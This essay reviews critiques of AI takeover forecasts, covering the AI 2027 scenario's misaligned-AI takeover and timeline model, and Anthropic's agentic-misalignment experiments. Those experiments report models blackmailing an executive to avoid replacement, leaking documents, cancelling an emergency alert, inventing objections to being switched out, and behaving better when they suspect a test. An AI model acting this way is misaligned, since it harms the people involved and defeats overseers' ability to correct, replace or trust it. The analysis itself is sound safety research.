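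The calculation also assumes that each argument describes a separate problem, which favors Kendiukhov's conclusion. But some of the book's arguments support steps that every disaster scenario requires. If a superintelligence could not defeat humanity, or would not want anything that conflicts with human survival, the book's title would be false however many other arguments held. A reader who found mistakes in 24 of 25 arguments would also have good reason to examine the last one very closely.

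A milder version of his claim is easier to defend. According to Mowshowitz, the researcher Steven Byrnes agreed with about 90 percent of the book, disputed some of the reasoning, and thought the remaining arguments were more than enough for its conclusions. Another reviewer, who writes as Nostream, thought accepting any one of several objections would lower the risk, and put the risk at 10 to 20 percent. Mowshowitz objected that breaking one dangerous chain of events doesn't make people safe if there are others. To settle this, they would have to check whether each objection breaks only one chain or removes a step that all the chains share.

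The book's proposal for a worldwide halt is easier to defend than its title. A 10 percent chance of extinction would be too low to support the prediction that everyone dies, but it would still justify drastic action, since few people would board an aircraft with a 10 percent chance of crashing. That doesn't establish that a halt is the right action. A halt would also have to work and be better than slower development with strict testing, and Kendiukhov doesn't compare the two.

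## The dated forecast in AI 2027

Yudkowsky and Soares set the Sable story in an unspecified near future, so it has no dates that could turn out to be wrong. The AI Futures Project, a small non-profit, gave dates for the events in AI 2027, which it published in April 2025. The scenario covers the following five years, at first almost month by month, and includes figures for computing power, company revenue and public opinion. According to the project's website, its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, was a governance researcher at OpenAI, where he worked on scenario planning. He wrote AI 2027 with Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen. Romeo Dean forecast computing power and security, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging.

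Lifland explained the aims of AI 2027 in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He said people often talked about an AI takeover without working out what it would look like, and that a concrete story gives others something specific to disagree with. Critics have since objected to the forecast year, the statistics behind it and the causal argument.

### The story and its two endings

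In the story, AI systems get better at programming through 2025 and 2026, and a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses them to speed up its own research. By early 2026, its AI software improves 1.5 times as fast as it would without AI help. In early 2027, AI takes over nearly all the coding, and China steals a copy of OpenBrain's best model. Each generation of AI is then a better researcher than the last and improves its successor faster. This feedback takes OpenBrain from automated coding to superintelligence within about a year.

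The systems also become misaligned. At first they do things their makers didn't intend, but later versions pursue goals of their own. Staff find signs that the AI is sabotaging alignment research, and somebody resigns and leaks a memo about it to the *New York Times*. A committee of company and government people then votes on whether to slow down, knowing that China is only a few months behind because of the theft.

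If the committee votes to keep racing, the AIs design successors that share their goals, people hand them more and more decisions, and robots build more robots. The United States and China agree to merge their leading systems, not knowing both are misaligned. In 2030, the merged AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. If the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain spends a few months switching to a safer design, which happens to work. Humanity survives, though Scott Alexander expects in *Introducing AI 2027* (2025) that power would end up with fewer than a hundred technology magnates and officials.

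Lifland says the team tried for a while to write a happy ending that would hold up even if a pause of two or three months was too short to solve alignment, but nothing they wrote seemed realistic. They kept two endings partly because they worried that a single ending would make them look more confident than they were.

The core mechanism has three causal claims: AI can take over AI research, this speeds up progress enough to produce superintelligence very soon after, and the resulting systems are misaligned and gain control. The biological weapons are not part of it. Lifland considers human extinction "overdetermined" once everyone defers to misaligned AIs that run everything, so the weapons are just the method the authors picked.

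### What the authors meant by 2027

Lifland describes the scenario as an attempt to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail. On the most important points, such as whether the AIs are misaligned, the authors wrote what they thought most likely. They also had to fill in many details that they knew were unlikely, such as the particular goals the AIs develop, which they gave a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 percent.

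According to Alexander, Kokotajlo still thought 2027 was the single most likely year (the mode) for the intelligence explosion when AI 2027 came out, but his median, the date by which he thought the chance reached 50 percent, had moved to 2028. The mode and median can be years apart. If somebody gives 2027 a 25 percent chance, 2028 a 20 percent chance and 2029 a 15 percent chance, and spreads the remaining 40 percent over later years, the mode is 2027 but the median is 2029.

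The other authors had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning he saw a four in five chance that events would move more slowly. The authors kept the date partly because it "would be annoying to change".

Their method also tends to produce an early date. *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* (2025), the AI Futures Project's reply to critics, discusses an alternative story in which a market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protest delay the intelligence explosion into the next decade. If each independently had a 30 percent chance, none would be likely enough to include in a story made up of likely events, but the chance of at least one happening would be about 66 percent. A scenario that leaves out all three will therefore place the intelligence explosion earlier than its authors expect it.

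Critics who said in 2025 that 2027 was probably too early agreed with most of AI 2027's authors. But the authors can't claim that the dates were only illustrative, because they published a timeline model to support them and offered to bet on the results. They bet Diego Basch $100 at even odds that AI would reach their "superhuman coder" milestone by the end of 2028.

### China, tariffs and a Gallup poll

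The AI Futures Project's reply covers many objections to smaller details. The writer Azeem Azhar calculated that American tariffs could make an advanced AI data centre 15 to 17 percent more expensive. The AI Futures Project accepts this but points out that the computing power behind the largest AI system grows about fourfold a year, enough to make up for a 17 percent loss in about six weeks.

AI 2027 forecast that 4 percent of Americans would name AI as the country's most important problem in a 2027 Gallup poll. Other critics thought this was too low, because they expected more alarm once AI could hack on its own. The authors stood by the figure, partly because AI's most frightening abilities would stay secret and partly because this poll is hard to move. Only 1 percent had named climate change the month before. In August 2026, the authors called public concern their biggest predictive error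 so far, because the survey they were tracking had shown no increase. AI could automate research whatever the public thinks, so the error doesn't affect the mechanism. If anything, it makes the happy ending less likely, since politicians have less reason to slow down when voters don't care.

Max Harms, the MIRI researcher who later defended the Sable story against Collier, mostly liked AI 2027. He doubted that one company would be clearly ahead, that China would be falling behind, and that the Trump administration's AI policy would be sane and predictable. He also thought the scenario relied too heavily on humanoid robots. Other machines could easily replace the robots. The size of China's lag matters more, because the committee votes under pressure from a rival a few months behind. If China were five years behind, OpenBrain could pause for a long time, and a good ending would have been much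 easier to write.

Wei Dai, another commenter, attacked a detail in the slowdown ending. He asked why the AI that OpenBrain catches misbehaving lets its makers restrict it without a fight, when it knows how they would detect misbehavior and can probably read their messages. Kokotajlo called this a good objection and suggested that the AI might be much better at research than at office politics. He added that one could treat it as an objection to the plausibility of the slowdown ending. Refuting this detail would make the scenario more frightening, because it would leave only the ending in which people die.

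### titotal and the curve that reaches infinity

titotal, the physicist who investigated diamondoid bacteria, examined the timeline model in 2025. It forecasts when a superhuman coder will arrive, which titotal describes as an AI that could do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. One of its two methods uses measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR gives tasks to both people and AIs, and defines an AI's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the AI completes with a given success rate. The model used a success rate of 80 percent and began in 2025 with a horizon of 15 minutes.

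The authors gave roughly 40 percent probability to each of two curves. On the exponential curve, the horizon keeps doubling every 4.5 months. On the one they called superexponential, which just means faster than exponential, each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. If T₀ is the length of the first doubling and α is the fraction by which each one shrinks, n doublings take

t = T₀ × (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ) / α.

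titotal solved this for the horizon H at time t, starting from H₀:

H = H₀ × (1 − αt/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α)).

With the model's central values, the horizon H is 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58), where t is in months. The bracket reaches zero at 45 months, and because the exponent is negative, the horizon becomes infinite. The two curves are similar for the first year and then diverge sharply.

| Months after the start | Doubling every 4.5 months | Each doubling 10 percent shorter |
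|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 12 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | 9,900 hours |
| 45 | 256 hours | infinite |

The date when the time horizon becomes infinite depends only on T₀ and α, so it stays the same however weak the AI is at the start. An AI that could do only tasks that take a person 15 nanoseconds would reach 15-minute tasks after about 44 months and an infinite horizon a month later. Peter Johnson, a reader who had tried changing the starting value in the forecast's code, objected that the model would predict human-level AI within a few years even for "a sloth with an abacus".

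titotal acknowledged that a formula that fails eventually can still be a good approximation for a few years. The model also switches to another method once AI can automate coding. titotal's main complaint was that the authors had given little reason to choose this curve. They fixed α at 10 percent without explaining why or allowing for uncertainty. They argued that companies now release models sooner after training them, but titotal showed that this would make recent progress look faster than it was, and Lifland agreed to remove the argument. The authors also thought going from one-month to two-month tasks might be easier than going from one-day to two-day tasks. titotal doubted this because the internet has far more tutorials for short jobs than for long ones.

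The authors also cited a recent acceleration, with the horizon doubling every 3.5 months in 2024 and 2025, compared with every seven months over the whole period since 2019. The faster rate was estimated from a handful of models, and METR itself had warned that it might be a one-time boost.

The AI Futures Project conceded that it had implemented the superexponential trend "in a quick-and-dirty way" and should explain more clearly how much the results depended on it. It still thought faster-than-exponential growth was a real possibility. It also said its views relied more on the model's other method, which estimates how long AI will take to get from good benchmark scores to real work. titotal criticised that method too. Lifland's updated version of the model allowed for uncertainty in α.

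This critique seriously weakens the forecast. If a superhuman coder needs a horizon of ten working years, or about 20,000 hours, as Lifland assumed, the superexponential curve reaches it after 37 months and the exponential curve after 73, before any adjustment for AI speeding up research. Switching to the exponential curve therefore delays the milestone by three years. The threat model is unchanged except for the date, because the delay doesn't stop AI from automating research or affect whether the resulting systems would be misaligned. But many readers took the story seriously because it seemed to rest on careful modelling, and titotal gave them a good reason to reconsider.

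### Does everything speed up?

Steve Newman, a software engineer, objected to the feedback loop itself. AI 2027 estimated that researchers would need about a hundred years to reach full superintelligence without AI's help, but only about a year with it. Newman put the required speed-up at 250 times and pointed out that nearly every part of the research would have to accelerate by about that much. Under Amdahl's law, a speed-up of 250 times allows at most 0.4 percent of the original work to remain at its old pace. Pinker's point about slow experiments rests on the same limit.

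The AI Futures Project endorsed a reply by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. He thinks that if AIs are better than the best human researchers at everything, the only serious bottleneck is the computing power that experiments require, because no task is left that only people can do. Greenblatt accepts that this bottleneck could be very important. He guesses that the best employee at an AI company uses computing power ten times as effectively as the median one, and that AIs far better than both might get more than a hundred times as much out of each experiment. The second figure is an extrapolation, because nobody has observed a researcher that good. Newman's objection concerns how fast the loop runs once it starts, so it would apply just as well to a scenario dated 2047.

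### Buterin on attack and defence

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, expects superhuman AI later than 2027 but sets that disagreement aside. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he argues that the scenario gives the leading AI almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same. The scenario's infographic shows cures for cancer and even ageing by 2029, and he thinks a civilisation that can achieve this should also be able to protect itself from germs.

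Buterin starts with the biological weapons. Better ventilation, filters and ultraviolet lamps might cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of four, immediate warnings to infected people by a factor of three, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut transmission by a factor of 18. If each patient would otherwise infect 15 others, that number would fall to about 0.8 and the outbreak would die out. Devices that look for unfamiliar genetic sequences in the air could also detect a weapon designed to spread quietly. Buterin argues that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install these sensors and lamps.

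Buterin makes the same argument about hacking and persuasion, which addresses Lifland's likely reply that an AI already running the world has plenty of other routes. Software developers with access to superintelligent bug-finders could remove bugs before releasing their code, and people could use a personal AI, slightly less clever than the attacker's, to warn them of manipulation. A good chance that an attack would partly fail might be enough to deter an AI with a comfortable position to lose, though Buterin doesn't claim that humanity would win cleanly.

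Buterin lists three conditions for these defences to work. The AI must not already control local police and security systems, be able to hack all of them at once, or dominate public information so completely that nobody prepares. In the race ending, the first condition fails before the attack begins, because people have handed decisions to the AIs and China's AI, the second strongest, has merged with the strongest. Defences such as better ventilation don't help if the attacker operates them. Buterin replies that whether security becomes this centralised depends on choices governments will make over the next few years.

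His argument therefore depends on several AIs of similar strength remaining under separate control, so OpenBrain's lead over its competitors matters, though it looked like a minor detail. AI 2027 puts those competitors three to nine months behind, but in early 2026 the authors estimated that the top American companies were within two months of one another. The authors reply that even a small lead becomes a large gap in ability when progress is fast. If research runs at ten times its former speed, a two-month lead amounts to 20 months of ordinary progress. Buterin's defence is therefore more promising if Newman is right about bottlenecks.

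Buterin also draws different policy conclusions. If the danger is one dominant AI, helping a well-meaning American company win the race increases the risk. Banning openly available models may also increase it, because other people need strong AI to defend themselves. He still favours slowing AI development, and thinks his countermeasures become more realistic the later superintelligence arrives.

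### The forecast meets 2025 and 2026

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published by the AI Futures Project in February 2026, estimates that the measurable quantities moved at about 65 percent of the pace its authors had predicted. They had forecast a score of 85 percent by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, but the best model scored 74.5 percent. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion in October, not in June as forecast. Its annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion.

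Most of the descriptive predictions held. The scenario described AI agents that impressed people in demonstrations, bungled tasks in practice and began to change programming while the public paid little attention. It also predicted that no further incidents would be as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. The authors list the MechaHitler episode as a possible counterexample, since users had only partly provoked it.

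They also admitted an error in a graph they published with AI 2027. METR's time horizons were growing at 66 percent of the pace predicted by the curve on that graph, but were slightly ahead of a central run of the model in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027.

In July, Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note that newer data put the overall pace nearer 75 percent. In August, the team judged that the scenario had described coding automation in early 2026 very accurately, but that its next chapter, in which China's government pools its AI companies' efforts, had not come true.

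Their forecasts moved back and forth. By early 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" had slipped to late 2029. The term means an AI that a leading company would keep even if it had to fire all its human software engineers. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought his median forward to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved it to November 2027, while Halstead's median was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030.

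By then they had stopped relying mainly on time horizons, which they said had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need, and people disagree about how superexponential the trend is, which titotal had identified as the crucial assumption. They now prefer a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Its simplest form assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. At five months each, that takes about 21 months and gives May 2028. The full model gave Kokotajlo the earlier date.

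### The revision of November 2026

On November 5, METR reported after a visit to Anthropic that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (Scripps News, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI was now speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7, which put actual progress five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one, the chance of this had been less than 4 percent.

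In that update, every forecaster now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning an AI that would let a company do better with it and no human researchers than with the best human team and no AI. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows down.

Outsiders can't check much of the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the material that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR adds that much of this material had several plausible interpretations.

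Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares AI 2027 with figures that OpenAI and Google released on their staff's use of AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the scenario's time horizons were 111 times as long as those observed at OpenAI and 114 times as long as those at Google. Real work is messier than benchmark tasks, which need a clear pass or fail. The comparison is a strong reason to distrust forecasts that use benchmark horizons to measure what AI can do at work, although it includes little comparable data from Anthropic, which may be further ahead.

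Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, questions both the size of the acceleration and what would follow from it. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them up to 12 times as fast. Tadepalli calculates that with even a sevenfold speed-up, the company should rather lose 98 percent of its researchers than its AI models, and he doubts its researchers would accept that. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median respondent would give up 40 percent of their team's headcount to use the latest models instead of an older one. He infers a speed-up of about 1.3 times from that answer.

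Tadepalli also objects that METR studied only AI research. Getting from an excellent AI researcher to an AI that surpasses experts in every field may require data from those fields, which more AI research can't supply. If so, the second claim in AI 2027's mechanism could be wrong even if the superhuman AI researcher arrives on the forecast date.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the same two questions but answers the second more favourably to AI 2027. He sees strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, and moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating until it produced superintelligence. Evidence about a date can also be evidence about a mechanism. If the feedback loop runs faster than expected, that suggests both that superintelligence will arrive earlier and that the loop is stronger, so a slower loop should count somewhat against both.

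### When the year is load-bearing

The year doesn't affect whether AI could automate its own development and escape control, but it does affect whether somebody has to act by 2027, and much practical planning also depends on it. Suppose that in August 2026 governments had begun negotiating a treaty on AI research and expected it to take effect in January 2030. Lifland's forecast at the time gave an even chance that an automated coder would arrive before the treaty took effect, and Kokotajlo's gave a chance of nearly 90 percent. Although they share a threat model and wrote the scenario together, the treaty is a reasonable plan on Lifland's forecast and probably useless on Kokotajlo's.

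Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under half. He thinks a plan is bad if it assumes that superintelligence can't arrive that year, or if it fails when superintelligence takes longer. A company that stops all long-term safety research to prepare for 2027 would make the second mistake. A modest change in the forecast matters less to someone who follows his advice, because their plan doesn't rely on one date.

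The title invited attacks on the year, which is one of the few things most people know about the scenario. Few read as far as Alexander's remark about the 80th percentile. Bostrom had written in advance that his argument didn't need an early date, so Etzioni's survey was a poor reply to it. But AI 2027 put the date on its cover and modelled it, and its authors took bets on it, so objecting to the date is fair. The precision also brought attention, including almost a million visitors to the website within weeks, and made it possible to calculate that progress was running at 65 percent of the predicted pace. The charge of unfalsifiability that Barnett and colleagues brought against Yudkowsky and Soares therefore doesn't apply here.

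In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, Harms predicted that readers would later call the scenario too fast. If 2028 begins without superintelligence, many surely will, but how much that should count against the threat model depends on which forecast they hold it to. Take a reader who thinks the mechanism is as likely as not to be real. On Alexander's original description, a real mechanism had about a 20 percent chance of playing out by the end of 2027, so its failure to do so lowers the reader's estimate from 50 percent to

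(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5) = 44 percent.

If a real mechanism had a 50 percent chance of producing AI that automates all white-collar work by then, the absence of such AI would lower the estimate to 33 percent. The 50 percent figure is the middle of the range the authors gave in November 2026. That newer forecast assumes no deliberate slowdown, so a slowdown would change the calculation.

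## Anthropic's blackmail experiments and the charge that they were contrived

In June 2025, Anthropic published an experiment in which AI systems blackmailed a fictional executive, and critics called it contrived. A forecaster may wait years to learn whether a wrong detail mattered, but researchers can change a detail in an experiment and run it again. Several people have since tested which parts of Anthropic's scenario produced the blackmail.

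Each language model in the experiment played Alex, an AI that handled email at a fictional company and could send messages without anyone's approval. Its instructions gave it the main goal of serving American interests. The emails showed that the company was adopting a more global outlook and that an executive named Kyle Johnson would replace Alex with a new system later that day. They also showed that Johnson was having an affair, but nobody told Alex to blackmail him.

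The researchers ran this scenario 100 times with each of 16 models from several companies. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed Johnson in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. Others did so much less often. GPT-4o's rate was 15 percent, and Llama 4 Maverick never blackmailed him until a small addition to the prompt raised its rate to 12 percent. Before blackmailing him, models often acknowledged in their written reasoning that doing so was wrong.

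Anthropic presented the work as an early warning. Willison (2026) quotes a member of its alignment team who said another purpose was "to have something to describe to policymakers" that was visceral enough to make the risk feel real. The blackmail attracted attention, but it also gave critics something vivid to attack, as the nanomachines and Sable's giant cancer had.

### Hundreds of prompts

The first objection concerns how the researchers arrived at the scenario. They revised their prompts repeatedly to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave. Aengus Lynch, a co-author, described "iterating hundreds of prompts" in remarks that Mowshowitz quotes in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*. The researchers also closed off alternatives to blackmail. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Johnson's mind, that the chief executive and the board were out of reach, and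 that Johnson's likely successors agreed with him. Anthropic did this partly so that any misbehaviour would take a single, easily counted form.

A search like this makes the 96 percent easy to misread. Suppose that only one prompt in 200 leads to blackmail. Someone who tries 300 prompts still has a 78 percent chance (1 − 0.995³⁰⁰) of finding at least one that does, and can then measure a very high rate on that prompt. The rate would be correct, but it would not show how often ordinary prompts lead to blackmail. Anthropic acknowledged this limit, writing that it knew of no such case in real use and did not expect these scenarios to be common for the models of the time.

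The search explains the results for other companies' models less well, because the researchers had not tuned the prompts on them. Mowshowitz thinks this makes it much less likely that the blackmail is a strange edge case. But the models aren't independent, since their makers train them on much of the same text.

Anthropic itself raised the further problem that the prompts put all the important facts close together, which may have had a "Chekhov's gun" effect. Anton Chekhov advised playwrights that a gun shown in the first act should go off later, and a model trained on many stories may likewise predict that somebody will use the affair.

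Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), of the UK government's AI Security Institute, make the most scholarly version of the charge in *Lessons from a Chimp*. They compare research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The psychologist Herb Terrace ended much of the excitement about those attempts when he reviewed recordings of his chimpanzee Nim and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see. Researchers who write a story in which blackmail is the way to succeed may be doing something similar. Summerfield and colleagues accept that models can produce harmful behaviour in such a story. But they argue that this reveals little about how prone models are to such behaviour, since nobody knows whether the models would do the same in a less contrived setting.

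When a model wavers between finishing a task and obeying an order to shut down, the story makes the wavering look sinister. Summerfield and colleagues also propose what amounts to a replacement test, which creates the same conflict with desserts. Researchers would tell a model to recommend one dessert and inform it that another is better. If it wavers there too, the researchers have found only that models handle conflicting instructions badly. This is a good test for shutdown experiments like Palisade's, but it suits the blackmail experiment less well, because no instruction called for blackmail, and blackmail would harm a real executive whatever its cause.

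Their complaint that studies of scheming often lack control conditions applies even less to this experiment. Anthropic ran versions with no threat to the model and no conflict over goals, and in those versions none of the 16 models blackmailed anyone.

### The missing threat model

The blogger nostalgebraist attacked the study very harshly, but later explained that its lack of a clear threat model was a bigger problem than its lack of realism. A clear threat model would describe a situation that could arise in reality, in which an AI model would receive messages like those in the test, respond as it did in the test, and do obvious harm as a result. Anthropic's readers had to guess what the real situation was supposed to be. The scenario was so odd that nostalgebraist couldn't imagine a real equivalent, or be confident that the model's behaviour would be wrong in it.

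Anthropic could have answered a complaint about the affair by changing it to tax fraud, but that would not have addressed nostalgebraist's question about how behaviour in any such test would lead to harm outside it.

In reply, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic agreed that the scenarios were unrealistic in many ways and described the study as an existence proof, which had only to show that at least one such situation exists. Anthropic had worked hard to train Claude not to do things like this, even in strange situations, so one clear failure showed that the training did not generalise as far as intended. Hubinger accepted that the model was probably continuing what it took to be a fictional story. He didn't think that excused the behaviour, because nobody can be sure that models never treat ordinary use as fiction. He compared the research programme to a binary search that starts with unrealistic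 scenarios that produce misbehaviour and realistic ones that don't, and gradually narrows the gap between them.

A contrived experiment can still prove that something is possible. If a manufacturer says that nobody can pick its lock, one picked lock refutes the claim, however long the job took. But the time matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to buy the lock. The study's results support Hubinger's conclusion about training, but a policymaker who hears "96 percent" may draw a conclusion about how often AI systems will blackmail people, and the results don't support that.

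One reader told Hubinger that the blackmail was not clearly wrong, since the researchers had designed the situation to make it as attractive as possible. The reader compared the study to giving a model the trolley problem, where diverting a trolley kills one person to save several, and then announcing that AI can choose murder. Hubinger answered that in some versions of the experiment the model had no higher purpose to serve and still blackmailed Johnson to avoid being taken offline.

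Mowshowitz sides with Hubinger and thinks it is usually a mistake to demand a detailed threat model, because it is bad enough that an AI doesn't act as its makers want. That is a fair defence of the research, but a government deciding what an AI email assistant may do still needs the steps nostalgebraist listed. *AIs will be used in unhinged configurations* partly answers this by arguing that real deployments also include bizarre set-ups, because of common prompting techniques and design quirks and bugs in the software around a model. This makes it more believable that a model will one day receive messages as odd as those in the test, though it doesn't show how often.

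### Changing one thing at a time

Anthropic tested the threat of replacement and the goal conflict separately. To test the threat alone, the researchers gave the model no goal and said that its replacement had the same priorities but performed better. To test the goal conflict alone, they studied leaking instead of blackmail. The model worked for a military contractor and could send confidential blueprints to a supposed rival that shared its goal, and the emails guaranteed that nobody would replace it. The table gives the results for six of the 16 models.

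| Model | Blackmail, threat and goal conflict | Blackmail, threat only | Leaking blueprints, goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% | 17% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |

The assigned goal was nearly incidental to Opus 4's blackmail, which fell by only ten percentage points without it. GPT-4.1's blackmail depended on the goal and stopped completely when it was removed. GPT-4.1 also leaked the blueprints almost every time, so it seems to have been serving its assigned goal rather than resisting replacement. The last column doesn't measure how often a conflict over goals alone would lead to blackmail, because the crime changed along with the motive.

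Even the threat-only result is hard to interpret. Some models wrote that self-preservation was critical. Others doubted the claim that the new system had the same priorities, or questioned the character of an executive who was having an affair. Anthropic suspected a mix of causes, including a desire to survive and bad reasoning.

Opus 4 also misbehaved when its goal was something other than serving American interests, though how often depended on the goal. When the researchers tested eight goals in the blueprint scenario, it leaked documents in 84 percent of runs when its goal was to protect individual autonomy, but in only 2 percent when its goal was to put ethical principles first. It also took harmful actions other than blackmail and leaking. In a version that Anthropic itself called "extremely contrived", Johnson was trapped in a room without enough oxygen, and Opus 4 cancelled the emergency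 alert in 65 percent of runs.

To test whether the model simply didn't know that the company would object, the researchers added instructions, including a ban on using personal affairs as leverage. Opus 4's blackmail rate fell from 96 to 37 percent. The wording of the prompt clearly matters a lot, but unclear instructions can't explain the remaining 37 percent.

### One sentence in the prompt

Critics also noticed a sentence telling the model to consider what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. One of them, Wyatt Walls, posted a test suggesting that this sentence alone caused the self-preservation. Lynch answered that the behaviour persisted without it. Mowshowitz reports both claims, and nostalgebraist's own experiments suggest how these seemingly contradictory claims could both be true.

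Hubinger had invited critics to build something better, and nostalgebraist had already begun. In the new versions, a company switches one feature of a product from Opus 4 to a competitor's model. The staff behave professionally and there is no suspicious rush. Opus 4 blackmailed someone in only one of 30 runs, but it accepted the change in only about half of them. Its responses in the others included leaking the affair to colleagues and inventing technical reasons why the switch was unsafe. This alarmed nostalgebraist much more than Anthropic's results did, because it was easy to picture a company sending Opus 4 messages like these.

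nostalgebraist then removed the disputed sentence from one of the new versions. In all ten runs, Opus 4 stopped reasoning about its own survival and tried to help with the switch. But when nostalgebraist removed the same sentence from Anthropic's original scenario, the blackmail continued.

The sentence therefore affected the result in the mild scenario but was incidental in the original. This can happen when several details encourage the same behaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever at least two of three pressures are present: a deadline, a goal and the sentence. If all three are present, removing any one changes nothing, so a researcher who removes them one at a time will call each of them incidental, even though removing two would stop the misbehaviour. A defender of a threat model can make the same mistake by replacing one attacked detail at a time and finding each time that the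 conclusion still follows.

### Real or staged

The scenario was also a test, and the model might have detected this. Anthropic prompted Opus 4 to decide before acting whether it was in an evaluation or in real use. In 500 runs, it labeled the situation real 21.4 percent of the time and blackmailed Johnson in 55.1 percent of those runs. It labeled the situation an evaluation 64.8 percent of the time and blackmailed him in 6.5 percent of those runs. In the rest, it chose neither label.

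Both sides can use these figures. They amount to about 59 cases of blackmail when the model said "real" and 21 when it said "evaluation". Its overall rate was between 16 and 30 percent, depending on what it did in the 69 uncommitted runs, compared with at least 86 percent when the question wasn't raised. Asking about realism therefore removed most of the blackmail, which suggests that the original rates were fragile. But the model blackmailed more often when it said the situation was real, so an obviously artificial test might understate the danger.

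The second inference needs care because the researchers did not assign the model's belief at random. In runs where the model was already heading towards blackmail, it might also have been more likely to treat the scenario as real. Models' written reasoning also doesn't always reflect what drives their behavior, and Anthropic said it couldn't be sure of any of these conclusions.

Later researchers directly altered a model's recognition that it was being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in autumn 2025, did not blackmail anyone in this scenario. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that internal signals for "fake or suspicious content" had grown stronger over its training. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) found patterns linked to the words "fake" and "fictional" in the model's internal activity as it read the emails, before it had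 written anything. When researchers suppressed these patterns, the model sometimes resorted to blackmail. *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports that it did so in 13 of 180 runs (about 7 percent), up from none, while the share of runs in which it mentioned being in a test fell from 71 to 3 percent.

The unrealistic scenario seems to have hidden some of Sonnet 4.5's misbehaviour, rather than exaggerating it as the critics had argued. But interfering with a model's internal activity may have other effects, and the model still behaved well in 93 percent of runs.

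Anthropic has discounted good results for the same reason. Willison quotes its report on Claude Haiku 4.5, in which the company declined to publish full results from its blackmail tests because the model recognised them so often. If recognition can make a good result unrepresentative, it can also distort a bad one. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) describes an outside attempt to repeat the blackmail and espionage scenarios with newer models from several companies. The models generally rejected the harmful action, although some of the blackmail runs ended before they stated a decision. The scenarios were famous by then, so the models might have refused only because their training data included accounts of them.

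### Fixing the test score and fixing the cause

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) avoided this difficulty by experimenting mostly on Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, whose initial training took place before the blackmail study was published. They wanted to know what kind of training would stop the misbehaviour.

Anthropic's researchers first had Claude write thousands of situations resembling the tests, in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. They then trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to act unethically. This reduced its average rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent across three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Training on examples in which the AI also reasoned about its values brought the rate down to about 3 percent.

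Training on cases like the blackmail test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained this way before release, almost never committed blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training cases.

A good test score can hide misbehavior that the test doesn't cover. Suppose a model misbehaves 22 percent of the time in each of ten kinds of situation, and training lowers the rate to 3 percent only in the kind that researchers test. The average over all ten falls only to 20.1 percent. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

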